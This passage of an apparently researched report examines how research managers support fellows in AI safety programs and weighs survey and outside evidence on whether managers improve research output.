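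A manager can instead ask what the researcher knew when they chose the experiment, which quick checks they ran first, and how soon they changed course. The research lead or an outside expert may have to judge whether the checks were good enough. Tomasik, in *Thoughts on management style*, says that managers of researchers need some modesty about their own opinions, so they don't reward only people who share them. Tomasik still wants regular feedback and for managers to say when work drifts too far from what they expect.

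Researchers also need to know those expectations in advance. *Performance and Growth*, a guide to managing people, recommends writing them down before the review period starts and discussing progress all year, so that nothing in the review is a surprise. It also recommends discussing pay in a separate meeting, because people stop listening to feedback once money comes up. In research, it makes sense to expect things within the person's control, such as testing a method against a simple alternative before writing it up, rather than showing that the method outperforms it.

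AI companies have published very little about how their managers handle underperformance. The resident at Constellation said several residents found that more senior colleagues did not always make their expectations clear and sometimes dropped tasks that were not urgent. Managers could easily mistake the effects for underperformance, because even a capable junior researcher will have little to show for a week spent guessing what a manager wants.

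If the expectations were clear and the work is still poor, the manager has to describe the gap, agree with the researcher on what should improve and by when, and explain what will happen if it does not. The people manager who ran the feedback rounds thought teams needed this much clarity for any collaboration longer than about two months. An employer may eventually dismiss the researcher, so the manager needs a written record and advice from human resources. A fellowship manager can't do much about a serious skill gap in six weeks, but can be frank about the fellow's chances of an extension and help them choose a smaller project they can finish.

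### Making it safe to report bad news

Suppose a manager supports ten projects, and four are in trouble. The manager praises good news and responds to bad news by asking whether the fellow worked hard enough. Three of the fellows on the troubled projects say they are on schedule, and the fourth admits that their main experiment failed. The manager now believes that nine projects are healthy and that the honest fellow is the weakest. That fellow has a reason to say less next week, and the manager won't offer the other three help until they can no longer hide their problems.

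Psychological safety is a team's shared sense that people can ask questions, disagree and admit mistakes without embarrassment or punishment. *Ten simple rules for effectively assessing lab environments* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who admits forgetting to order a chemical and promises to improve their system.

For *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor*, Antes, Kuykendall and DuBois (2019) asked nearly 1,500 university leaders and administrators to nominate federally funded American researchers known for both excellent work and integrity. After a panel reviewed 73 nominations, the team interviewed 52 laboratory heads by telephone for an hour each and looked for recurring practices that encouraged rigorous research.

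The most common practice was holding regular team meetings, which 83% of the scientists described. In these meetings, people showed their data, including unwanted results, and colleagues looked for problems. One scientist told the team that "progress is getting the results that the experiment gives us". Another warned that people go into "safe mode" when a leader shouts at them or calls them incapable. Some scientists talked about their own mistakes to encourage others to do the same.

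Most of these laboratory heads (61%) described scrutinizing data and findings, and some wanted to see the raw data themselves. A research manager can do something similar by thanking a fellow for reporting a failed experiment and then asking to see how it failed.

The interviews are a good source of practical ideas, but weak evidence that the ideas work. Antes and colleagues told the leaders that the study was meant to understand the success and integrity of exemplary researchers, then relied on what the leaders said about themselves. They did not interview the leaders' staff or study ordinary laboratories, where leaders may hold the same meetings with worse results. The leaders also ran their own laboratories, whereas a research manager may have to persuade a mentor to respond calmly to bad news.

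Studies of whole teams give some further support. *Implementing an evidence-based competency model for science team training and evaluation* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which teams with more psychological safety were more committed, learned more and performed better. These are associations, and people may find it easier to speak freely in a team that is already doing well. *Post-doctoral fellow and faculty perceptions and experiences of inclusion* (2025), based on interviews at academic medical centers, found that feeling safe helped people ask for extra support with their research. The investigators interpreted what participants described as "psychological safety", a term the participants never used.

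Hospitals face the same difficulty as the manager with ten projects. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025), a systematic review, warns that a team reporting few errors may be performing well or may be afraid to report them. Only five of the nine relevant studies found a significant link between psychological safety and patient safety. In one study, psychiatric units with less psychological safety restrained patients more often, while units with more of it used seclusion more. If a manager encourages people to speak up and then hears about more problems, the increase does not by itself show whether the research has become better or worse.

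In ERA's survey, fellows said managers made them feel safe to raise ideas, questions and concerns. Fellows who felt less safe may have been less likely to answer.

### Conflict between collaborators

The people manager working with Perez's fellows once tried to handle a team's communication for them. Every member had privately told the manager they were unsure of their responsibilities or where the project was going, and the manager raised the common complaints in group meetings. The manager later wished they had brought the team together and encouraged members to give one another feedback directly, since the team had to work together for another one to three months.

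Suppose two fellows share a project, and one thinks the other keeps rewriting their code without asking. The manager can meet each fellow alone to hear what happened and find out whether either is afraid of the other. If neither is, a joint meeting is usually better than more private ones. The first fellow can describe a particular change and how many hours they lost to it, and the second may explain that the old code gave wrong results. They can then agree not to change shared code without messaging each other, and the manager can ask both a week later whether the rule is working.

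Harassment, threats and discrimination are matters for human resources or community staff, because the manager isn't trained to investigate them and a joint meeting could put the person who complained at further risk. An accusation of data fabrication also needs a formal process, which should begin by preserving the original files.

### Job and grant applications

Fellowship managers spend more time on fellows' careers as the program nears its end. In *About my Job*, Holmes lists career guidance, mock interviews and help with applications. ERA's managers also told fellows about job openings and introduced them to other researchers, which some fellows expected to lead to future work.

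Judging by Arcadia's hiring process, it might also help a fellow to practice writing a research proposal in four hours, then ask the manager which parts a grader would not understand. References carried a lot of weight, so the manager can encourage the fellow to show the mentor finished work well before asking for a reference. Draganov and Robertson also thought a written reference from a senior person helped with grant applications, and they advised applicants to the funder Coefficient Giving not to shrink their requests in advance. One reader suggested adding a list of people the applicant had discussed the project with and what each of them thought.

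The manager also has to be honest about how uncertain a fellow's next step is. One commenter on a 2026 post about mental health cited a dataset of 647 people who had completed AI safety or governance fellowships, 21.5% of whom had done more than one. A fellow with a family or an expiring visa may not be able to accept another three-month position, and may be better off with a permanent job outside the field. The manager can help them compare the two, but visa questions need an immigration lawyer.

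### Exhaustion and self-doubt

Chronic strain seems to be common among people who work on AI risk. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, discussed a survey of people working on AI, animal welfare and other causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% reported imposter syndrome (a fear of not deserving one's place), 59% had experienced burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

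Julian Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, acknowledged that people with mental health problems may have been more likely to respond. Hazell assumed that the results would be similar for AI safety alone, but had not checked. Readers disagreed about the cause. One suspected ordinary causes such as long hours and competition for status, because early-career academics report comparable problems. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another reader thought that working on possible catastrophes added a separate burden.

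How a manager can help depends on what is causing the distress. If a fellow can't sleep because they don't know whether they will have an income in March, an early answer about the extension will help more than advice about relaxation. The resident at Constellation described someone who burned out quickly, and workload alone did not seem to explain it. This person already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at evening events. Just shortening their working day might not have solved the problem.

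Jeffrey Heninger wrote in the MATS recruitment post that some fellows benefit most from detailed discussion of their research, others from help with scheduling, and others from having someone to talk to about the emotional difficulty of an intensive program. A fellow whom Heninger had supported commented that they could imagine having been much more miserable without a research manager. Avery Griffin found it fulfilling to see fellows who had been very anxious at the start go on to publish great work. A recruitment post is likely to attract and include favorable stories, but ERA's fellows also reported that managers gave them emotional support and tried to build their confidence.

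Reassurance works best when it is specific and true. A fellow who thinks they are the slowest person in the program may feel better after hearing that the same experiment took everyone else three weeks too. If they really are behind because they have never used the software before, they need someone to teach them to use it, because telling them they deserve their place won't solve the problem.

Even attentive managers miss problems. Griffin said that finding out what people are not saying is a rare skill. Sometimes people have not yet admitted the problem to themselves. In each of the two full feedback rounds with Perez's fellows, one person realized while writing their comments that they could not emotionally bear to continue as things were. The manager had been meeting both of them at least weekly and had discussed the relevant problems with them.

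### When to bring in a specialist

A manager can move a deadline, cut an experiment or insist on a week off, but cannot diagnose or treat an illness. If someone's low mood, panic or sleeplessness lasts for weeks or keeps them from functioning, they need a doctor or therapist. If they may be about to hurt themselves, the manager has to get emergency help at once, even after promising to keep the conversation private.

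Finding the right therapist can take effort for researchers who are anxious about AI risk. Greenberg explained that cognitive behavioral therapists often ask anxious clients to consider the evidence for and against a fear. This can help someone who worries that a friend dislikes them, but is much less useful to a researcher who has already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. Hazell proposed a vetted network of therapists who have worked with such clients, and training for managers in supporting their staff.

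But more specialists may not be enough. A professional coach replied to Hazell that one directory already listed 80 coaches and therapists, but people were not contacting them. In nearly five years, the coach had received perhaps a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community outside its conferences. A manager can make it easier for a fellow to contact one by suggesting two or three names, checking whether the employer or program will pay, and keeping the fellow's calendar free for the appointment.

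## How much research expertise a manager needs

Most practitioners think a research manager needs less research expertise than a research lead. If the job required as much, organizations could simply give it to their senior researchers. Practitioners disagree about how much expertise a manager does need, partly because they have different tasks in mind. A manager who helps a fellow plan the week can leave technical judgments to the mentor, but one who evaluates researchers or ends their projects has to make those judgments or know whose to trust.

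### Why the job might be separate

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers. The article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, and recommends the job to project managers, people managers and executive coaches if they have some familiarity with AI safety research. Kidd is not a neutral source, because MATS benefits when more people apply for its jobs, but MATS would gain nothing by hiring people who can't do the work.

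The London practitioner who prefers the title "research coach" puts even less weight on expertise. In *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, this manager treats everything an applicant needs, including knowledge of AI safety, as learnable later, except wanting to help people. The manager also dislikes the process of doing research and finds software engineering unsatisfying, which would make a senior researcher's job a poor fit.

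Even a senior researcher who could do all of a manager's work may have better uses for the time. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. If a mentor with four fellows also did the manager's work, it would take another six hours a week, at Holmes's rate of 1.5 hours per fellow.

*How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (Garvin, 2013) describes how Google's founders got rid of engineering managers in 2002 to speed up the development of ideas. They gave up after a few months because too many people were taking their expense reports and personal conflicts directly to Larry Page, one of the founders. Someone needed to handle those problems, but it didn't need to be one of the company's most valuable technical minds.

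Someone outside the research relationship may also notice things that the people in it miss. Two specialists can spend three meetings on a strange result without asking whether it affects the paper's main claim. One MATS fellow valued having "an orthogonal perspective" from someone other than the mentor. A mentor who had worked without a research manager guessed that a manager would handle productivity problems and personal conflicts better than the mentor could.

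These are good reasons to have someone other than the mentor do the work, but they don't show that this person can do it without research knowledge.

### Where a lack of expertise does harm

Suppose a fellow has built a lie detector for language models and reports that it catches 95% of lies. A manager with no technical background congratulates the fellow and helps them plan the paper, whereas one who had run similar experiments would ask how often the detector flags true statements. If it flags 20% of them, and 50 of every 1,000 statements are lies, the detector catches about 48 lies but also flags 190 true statements, so about four out of five flags are wrong.

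General questions about priorities would probably not have exposed this. The fellow believes the result is good and would explain confidently why it matters. The manager's encouragement then does some damage, because the fellow may take it as a second opinion.

MATS's managers write in their recruitment post that a manager needs some technical background as well as a friendly, supportive manner, and that useful feedback takes relevant knowledge and research experience. In its October 2026 job posting, MATS asks for less. It requires a bachelor's degree in a science, technical or social science subject, or equivalent experience, and two to five years of relevant work, which can include research management that is "not necessarily technical". Applicants must know the basic ideas behind AI safety. Deep familiarity with the research and a PhD are advantages but not requirements.

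The difference may be smaller than it looks. A job posting lists the minimum requirements, whereas the managers described what makes someone good at the job. MATS also employs managers with different specialties, so a former executive coach can ask a colleague with an engineering background to look at a fellow's code.

Holmes thought deep technical understanding was often unnecessary, but had an engineering degree and ten years' experience as a technical product manager, so even a project in an unfamiliar field would not have been completely foreign. *About my Job* lists "pseudo-mentorship" among the services Holmes aimed to offer, such as advising on whether a research direction was tractable, whether it served the goals of AI safety, and which experiments to run. Someone who had only managed people would struggle to give that advice. Holmes thought part of a manager's skill was knowing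 their own strengths and finding where these matched a fellow's needs.

Researchers may also ignore a manager they think does not understand the work. Garvin writes that many engineers have long believed management does more harm than good, and Google's staff respect technical expertise and good ideas more than titles. A fellowship manager can't rely on a title either, and usually has no say over pay. A fellow who finds the manager's technical comments useless may stop mentioning technical problems, and the manager would then lose much of the information they need to help with anything else.

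A manager's research expertise also has limits. In *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, Austin says little about managers' technical skill. Austin adapts an older passage on leadership to argue that a competent researcher facing a decision understands the situation better than a senior person further from it. Even an expert manager depends on what the researcher reports, though an expert is more likely to know which parts to doubt.

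### What mentors and fellows thought

After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors which skills research managers could develop, and 40% of those who had worked with one suggested more research experience. Some mentors clearly noticed a gap, but the program had at most 23 mentors, so 40% means no more than nine people. The question was also about what managers could improve, and all but one of the mentors who answered another question wanted to keep the same manager.

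One mentor wished the manager had asked more often for the mentor's opinion of the fellows. That complaint had little to do with research knowledge, and a senior researcher might not have asked any more often.

Fellows at ERA disagreed about how much research expertise their managers needed, and their answers seemed to depend on the type of project and the mentor. Mentors were usually more helpful on the substance of the research, but most fellows found it at least somewhat useful to discuss it with a manager too. ERA also thought that managers' value depended partly on how available the mentor was. A fellow whose mentor answers questions within a day has less need for a manager who can also answer them.

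Some ERA fellows saw their managers' lack of seniority as a drawback. ERA replied that junior people can have real expertise, although this is less common, and that more senior people might not have wanted the job. ERA also connected the complaint with lapses in professionalism, such as last-minute urgent messages. Part of the complaint may therefore have been about poor organization, which hiring someone with more publications would not necessarily fix.

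ERA's fellows also liked having several managers in the office, because they could ask more than one person for advice. A program can therefore make up for some gaps in a manager's knowledge by hiring people with different backgrounds and making it easy for fellows to talk to all of them.

### Evidence from outside AI safety

Researchers have studied the value of expert leaders in other fields, but mostly leaders with more power than a fellowship's research manager. The strongest claims for expertise concern the heads of whole organizations. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) examined 157 presidents of 55 British universities. Goodall measured each president's scholarly success by how often other academics had cited their work, adjusting for differences between disciplines. She measured each university's performance by how many of its departments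 received top grades in the Research Assessment Exercise, a national review of research quality, in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

Universities whose presidents were more highly cited tended to improve more. The presidents' citation scores averaged 9.6 at the ten universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001, compared with 3.1 at the ten that gained the fewest. A president's score that was ten points higher was associated with about four more top-rated departments nine years later, or three after Goodall accounted for the university's income and the president's age and discipline.

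Goodall checked whether universities that were already improving had attracted better scholars as presidents, and found that a university's performance in 1992 did not predict how highly cited its president was in 2001. However, presidents' citation scores in 1996 had no clear relationship with improvement over the next five years. Goodall suggested that leaders may need longer to change a university, and described the results as associations rather than clear cause and effect.

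Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States about why scholars might lead better. They thought scholars had more credibility, understood the university's work, set a higher standard for others, and showed staff and outsiders that research mattered. "You have to know the game; if not you lack credibility", said one former president. University heads have an obvious interest in this question, but their points about credibility and understanding could plausibly apply to research managers too. Setting a higher standard is different, because the British heads described doing it partly through appointments and promotions, which a fellowship manager does not control.

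Line managers, who directly supervise other staff, are a closer comparison. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used surveys of workers in all kinds of jobs, including about 6,000 young Americans, 1,600 people in Britain, and a larger American set with some 27,000 responses. In the larger set, workers who rated their supervisor's competence highest were almost a point more satisfied with their jobs, on a four-point scale, than those who rated it lowest. The relationship was weaker but still present among people who stayed in the same job and workplace while their rating of the supervisor changed.

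In the British survey, workers rated whether their supervisor could do the worker's job and whether the supervisor knew their own job well. When Artz and colleagues considered both ratings together, a rise from the lowest to the highest rating for knowing their own job went with an increase of about 0.8 points in satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The same rise in the rating for being able to do the worker's job went with an increase of less than 0.2 points. A research manager's skill at managing may therefore matter more to researchers than the ability to run their experiments.

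This evidence is only suggestive, since few of the workers were likely to have been researchers and employers had not assigned supervisors at random. Artz and colleagues also measured workers' satisfaction rather than work quality, and a researcher could be very happy with a manager who never notices a flawed experiment.

People often cite Project Oxygen, Google's study of its own managers, to argue that technical skill matters little. Google analyzed more than 10,000 data points from performance reviews and feedback surveys, as well as interview notes. Garvin explains that the team compared managers in the top and bottom quarters for performance and staff satisfaction, then interviewed high- and low-scoring managers. Neither the interviewers nor the managers knew who had scored well. The team identified eight behaviors of good managers, which applied mainly to people leading small and medium-sized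 teams. The first on the list was being a good coach, and the last was having the technical skills to advise the team.

Google's analysts ranked technical expertise last among the eight behaviors of good managers, according to ABA Journal's *Google Statisticians Study Performance Reviews for Good Manager Skills*, which summarizes a New York Times report. It remains on Google's current list of ten. Google had been promoting people to management because of their technical expertise. If nearly all of its engineering managers were already experts, differences in expertise could not explain much about which of them managed well. The ranking is therefore little reason to put someone with no engineering background in charge of engineers, though it is a good reason not to promote the best engineer automatically.

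The closest evidence comes from studies of supervisors in research and development laboratories. *Supervisors in R & D laboratories* (Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, 2004) covered 2,172 technical professionals. Those whose supervisors had stronger technical, people and administrative skills found their work environment more stimulating, and people in more stimulating environments performed better and were more satisfied. People and administrative skills were more strongly linked to a stimulating environment than technical skills were. An earlier paper on the same professionals, *The technical supervisor as captain and catalyst* (Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, 2002), also found that people and administrative skills did more than technical skills to help supervisors act as "catalysts".

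This fits what the London practitioner and 80,000 Hours say about how important it is to be good with people. But supervisors in such laboratories usually have technical training, so the comparison was probably between more and less expert supervisors rather than between experts and outsiders. None of these studies covered support staff who, like many fellowship managers, advise researchers without having authority over them.

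### What different tasks require

For logistics, a manager mainly needs to know how the organization works, such as who approves spending and how long reimbursements take. A little technical vocabulary also helps. A fellow who asks for "more compute" may need a processor with more memory or just more hours on the same one, and a manager who can't tell the difference may spend a week getting the wrong thing.

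**Planning** requires a general understanding of how research goes wrong, which a manager can learn in any field. For example, first attempts often fail, and writing usually takes longer than people expect. If a fellow's last three tasks each took twice as long as planned, the manager can suggest doubling the estimate for the fourth without knowing anything about the method. The fellow or mentor has to explain which tasks depend on each other and whether a shortcut would spoil the result.

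An intelligent outsider reviewing a paper can point out an undefined term, an unreadable graph or a conclusion stronger than the results. Noticing what is missing takes more knowledge. A reader familiar with the field might see that the paper never compares a new method with the standard one, and it may take a specialist to know that another group published the same finding last year. CBAI looks for managers with experience in technical or governance research, and its paid test for applicants may include giving feedback on a research proposal. Such an exercise measures the relevant skill more directly than asking for a doctorate.

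A manager judging an experiment needs experience with the method or a similar one. In the lie-detector example, the manager would have needed to know that a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A manager who lacks that knowledge shouldn't tell the fellow that a result looks convincing until someone qualified has checked it.

Mentors at Algoverse, which runs an AI research program, do work that resembles a research manager's. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, they don't have to be technical experts because separate principal investigators provide that expertise. Anthropic, by contrast, expects its interpretability manager, who has to judge researchers' performance, to have technical knowledge.

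Deciding whether to end a project takes the most knowledge, because someone has to judge whether the idea can still work and whether another project would be a better use of the time. A manager without that knowledge can still get the experts to commit to a standard in advance. For example, if a project is building a lie detector, the mentor might agree in week two to stop the project in week six unless the detector beats a much simpler method that guesses long answers are lies.

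In week six, the fellow tests both methods on 100 statements. The detector gets 71 right and the simpler method gets 69. A manager who only checks whether the detector scored higher would let the project continue. One who knows basic statistics would see that a difference of two statements could easily be luck, and would ask the mentor whether to run a larger test or stop.

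## What is known about the effect of research managers

The main figures on how much research managers help come from MATS, which asked fellows and mentors to estimate the effect. Most thought there was a modest benefit. Studies of management in other kinds of laboratory have used stronger methods, but the managers in those studies usually had much more power than a fellowship's research manager.

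### What fellows and mentors reported in 2024

MATS surveyed its fellows at the end of the ten-week winter 2023–24 program, the first in which it offered research management widely. Of the 63 fellows, 56 answered, nearly all of whom had met with a research manager. Three questions concerned the size of the effect:

- By what percentage had research management changed the amount the fellow accomplished?
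- How many more productive hours had the fellow had over the ten weeks because of the meetings?
- How large a grant would the fellow have needed instead of the meetings to value the two equally?

MATS took the grant question from coach Lynette Bye's 2020 review of the impact of her own coaching. MATS also asked mentors the same three questions, and about 15 answered, judging by the totals it reported. In summer 2023, it had asked fellows about hours and grants for Scholar Support, the optional coaching service that research management replaced.

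| | Scholar Support, fellows, summer 2023 | Research management, fellows, winter 2023–24 | Research management, mentors, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in accomplishment, mean | Not reported | 14% | 12% |
| Increase in accomplishment, median | Not reported | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
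| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |

Fellows gave the MATS winter program as a whole 9.2 out of 10 and a net promoter score of +74, so they were considerably more enthusiastic about MATS than about its research management. The net promoter score is the percentage of fellows who answered 9 or 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the program, minus the percentage who answered 6 or less.

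Mentors gained fewer hours than fellows but put a higher price on the service. MATS suggested this was because mentors had better-paid jobs or valued their productivity more. Among people who reported gaining any hours, the grant figures averaged $690 per hour gained for mentors and $160 for fellows, whose stipend was $30 an hour. Some people reported no extra hours but still put a positive value on the meetings, so they evidently benefited in other ways, such as through reassurance or career advice.

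MATS also asked whether mentors could have provided the same help, and whether they would have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows, or about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have given them better support. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time, 36% that they probably would have, and 7% that they almost certainly would have.

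The answers about accomplishment and hours are hard to reconcile. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more, but the median gain of 10 hours is only 2.5% of the 400 hours a fellow works in ten 40-hour weeks. Talking fellows out of useless experiments could explain the difference, because they would get more done without working longer. But fellows who thought the meetings helped a bit, and couldn't measure how much, may also have picked 10% because it is a round number.

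### Why the mean fell while the median rose

The mean value that fellows placed on individual support fell by more than half between summer and winter, while the median rose by a third. Mean hours also fell and median hours also rose, but by smaller proportions.

A few very large answers can raise a mean without affecting the median. In summer 2023, one fellow valued Scholar Support at $40,000. MATS confirmed that this was not a typo, and the fellow explained that the coaching had helped them choose a project, set priorities, make career decisions and deal with personal difficulties. The total for productive hours implies that about 30 people answered the question about those hours. If the same number answered the grant question, the mean without this fellow would have been about $2,450 instead of $3,705.

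Research managers also began approaching nearly everyone instead of waiting for fellows to book sessions, which probably contributed to the result. This may have given the typical fellow a little more help and produced fewer extreme cases. The new service looks worse than the old one if only the means are compared, but better if only the medians are.

Neither conclusion is reliable, because the two surveys covered different people and programs of different lengths. The summer research phase lasted eight weeks, so the median gain was one hour a week in both programs. In the summer survey, MATS asked the questions only of fellows who had attended at least one session. The winter totals suggest that everyone who returned that survey answered the questions, including the few who had never met a manager.

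### The 2024 extension and a later estimate

36 fellows continued their projects in MATS's extension program from April to July 2024. MATS expanded its London research management team to the equivalent of two full-time staff and offered research management to every fellow by default. It concluded that managers were more helpful in the extension than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently.

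MATS based this conclusion on 16 responses to a survey near the end of the extension, 18 responses to a follow-up about five months later, and discussions with staff. It did not publish new estimates of hours or accomplishment. About 75% of the extension fellows had published their research in some form, but there is no way to tell how many would have done so without a manager.

The summer 2023 results offer some support for the idea that managers help most when mentors do less. Fellows who credited less of MATS's value to their mentor tended to report gaining more hours from Scholar Support. Coaches may have filled gaps that mentors left, but fellows who got a lot from coaching would credit a smaller share of the program's value to their mentor even if the mentor did no less.

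The extension fellows also described missed opportunities. Some junior fellows didn't know how to use a manager, and others wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody was overlooked. One group was extending a former fellow's research, but nobody introduced the group to that fellow at the start. MATS thought an early conversation could have saved several weeks, far more than the ten hours the median fellow reported gaining from a whole program.

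In MATS's recruitment post, Daniel Filan wrote that fellows on average estimated they got 18% more done because of research management, compared with 14% in the 2024 survey. Filan did not name the survey behind the 18% figure or say how many people answered it. In a comment on the post, one former fellow estimated that their own productivity and later prospects had improved by more than 100%. In a survey of 56 people, a single answer of 100% adds almost two percentage points to the mean, so a few such answers could account for much of the difference between the two figures.

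### Does a manager add a whole fellow?

Filan used the 18% figure to estimate what one manager contributes. If a manager supports about six fellows and each gets 18% more done, the total gain is 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, or slightly more than the output of one extra fellow. Filan thought it was "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers could be taken at face value. The result depends heavily on which estimate goes into the calculation:

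| Estimated gain per fellow | Gain from six fellows, in fellows' output |
|---|---|
| 18%, Filan's figure | 1.08 |
| 14%, winter mean | 0.84 |
| 10%, winter median | 0.60 |
| 21 hours out of 400, winter mean | 0.32 |
| 10 hours out of 400, winter median | 0.15 |

The median-based rows describe six typical fellows and leave out the few who gain most, so the means are better for adding up a program's total benefit. The choice between the two questions matters even more, because the estimate is most of a fellow when based on accomplishment and about a third of a fellow when based on hours.

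The gain of 1.08 is a multiple of an unmanaged fellow's output, because fellows compared their output with what they would have done without a manager. Fellows with managers produce 18% more than that, so the gain is 1.08 ÷ 1.18, or about 0.92 of a managed fellow's output.

The calculation also treats all output as equally valuable. Persuading a fellow to abandon a project that would have misled other researchers does more good than helping another finish a third experiment that nobody will use, even though the fellow who abandons the project may accomplish less. Adding percentages across fellows also assumes that each fellow's work matters equally, but MATS expects a small number of fellows to account for most of its impact. A manager who greatly helps one of them might be worth far more than 1.08 average fellows, and one who helps only the other fellows might be worth much less.

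Filan's calculation also leaves out any benefit to mentors, which makes the total too low. On the other hand, it assumes that the average gain would stay the same whichever six fellows a manager supported, which raises the total. For a manager with twelve fellows, the same method would double the estimate, even though each fellow would probably get less attention.

Whether a manager is worth hiring also depends on the cost. The winter 2023–24 program had roughly three fellows for every mentor, so a manager with six fellows would work with about two mentors. Together, those eight people would value the manager's help over ten weeks at about $22,000 using the mean grant values, or $12,000 using the medians. Ten weeks' pay at the bottom of the range MATS advertised in Berkeley in 2026 is $25,000. Since managers often spend half their time on other work for the program, their help to fellows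 and mentors may be worth roughly what it costs. But these values reflect how much people thought the meetings benefited them, while the reason for funding a fellowship is its effect on the risks from AI.

### How far to trust the surveys

Everyone who answered had to guess what would have happened without a manager. A fellow who met with one weekly for ten weeks can't know whether, without the meetings, they would have missed deadlines or asked a friend for advice and done just as well. People can often say whether a conversation was useful, but they have little basis for choosing between 5% and 15%.

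Gratitude may also have raised the estimates, since a fellow who liked their manager might not want to write that the meetings had achieved nothing. MATS ran the surveys, employed the managers and decided which fellows could continue. The summer survey was not fully anonymous, because MATS was able to follow up with the fellow who had answered $40,000.

Missing answers are a smaller problem for the main winter survey than for the extension, where half of the fellows or fewer answered each MATS survey. Even if all seven fellows who did not answer the winter survey had gained nothing, the mean increase in accomplishment would have fallen only from 14% to about 12%.

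The most serious weakness is that MATS had no comparison group. A program could compare the work of fellows with and without managers instead of asking people to imagine the alternative. But it would have to assign managers in a way unrelated to how well fellows were likely to do. If struggling fellows were more likely to get a manager, managers would appear to make research worse.

### New heads for India's public laboratories

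In a natural experiment, rules or accidents divide people into groups almost as randomly as a lottery would. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) studied one in India's 42 public research and development laboratories, which employed about 12,500 scientific and technical staff.

In 1994, Raghunath Mashelkar took over the council that ran the laboratories. He wanted them to patent more inventions abroad and license them to multinational companies. The council couldn't raise scientists' salaries, but it began sharing 40% of licensing revenue and corporate project fees with staff. For patents licensed between 2001 and 2006, the average payment to an inventor was about $2,200, roughly 40% of a senior scientist's annual salary in 1999.

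The money made little difference at first. Many existing laboratory heads opposed working with multinationals. They controlled equipment purchases and, according to interviews by Choudhury and colleagues, withheld funds from scientists who wanted to develop commercial inventions. Mashelkar could replace heads only when their six-year contracts ended or they turned 60. New heads therefore arrived at different times, and the timing was unrelated to how well each laboratory was doing. Of the 42 laboratories, 36 received a new head.

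Choudhury and colleagues compared each laboratory before and after its new head arrived, using the other laboratories to account for changes that affected all of them. They also followed the publications of 595 scientists. They reported these increases:

| Outcome | Reported increase | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed abroad | 58% | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Licensing revenue from multinationals | 75% | Significant at the 5% level |
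| Articles per scientist | 11% | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Coauthors per scientist | 10% | Significant at the 5% level |
| h-index, a measure combining publications and citations | 16% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Citations per scientist | 22% | Not statistically significant |

A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time. By that common standard, the evidence is suggestive for more patents and articles and weak for more citations.

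The results also depend on timing. The main analysis measured patents one year after a new head arrived and licensing revenue two years after. When Choudhury and colleagues measured patents after two years and revenue after one, the estimated increases fell to about 32% for patents and 30% for revenue, and neither was statistically significant. Another version of *Do Managers Matter?* gives the same main figures for patents and licensing but reports a 22.7% increase in coauthors, more than twice the published figure. These differences are a reason to trust the direction of the findings more than their exact size.

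Even if the estimates are right, they measure the effect of replacing a laboratory's head, and adding a manager to a research team may not raise its output by similar amounts. The new heads controlled resources and got the job because they agreed with Mashelkar's reforms, and most of those appointed after 1994 had spent their whole careers in the council's laboratories. Choudhury and colleagues found no further improvement when a second new head replaced the first, so the laboratories may have benefited mainly from losing a head who was blocking the work.

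A fellowship's research manager can't approve equipment or change what the organization rewards. The Indian study suggests that this limit matters, because scientists with good incentives still achieved less when someone above them withheld resources. It provides little evidence about how much a manager could do without control of the budget.

### Separating management from research

A more relevant question is whether teams do better when someone other than the lead scientist manages the project. In *Managing individual research productivity in academic organizations*, Ryazanova and Jaskiene (2021) reviewed 46 studies of what organizations can do to raise individual academics' output, after excluding studies that made little effort to separate cause from coincidence. They had high confidence in the causal claims of only eight studies and moderate confidence in the other 38.

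Ryazanova and Jaskiene's review reports that separating the roles of research manager and scientist is associated with more papers, especially in larger teams, but also with less-cited research. Academics in formal mentoring programs also published more. Such mentoring resembles the individual support in a fellowship, though the review gives no result for its effect on citations.

The finding about separate managers comes from a single survey. *Management of Science, Serendipity, and Research Performance* (Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2015, uses answers from about 4,400 scientists in Japan and the United States. The scientists described their part in managing a project and said whether the project had answered a question that nobody had originally posed. The paper calls such a result serendipitous, and 56% of respondents reported one.

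Murayama and colleagues argued that scientists who manage their own projects can change course as soon as something unexpected turns up, while those with a separate manager must first persuade someone who is trying to deliver the original plan. They found that scientists who led the management of their own projects were more likely to report serendipity, but this advantage shrank as projects grew. Separate management was linked to more papers as projects grew, presumably because scientists on large projects had more administration to hand over.

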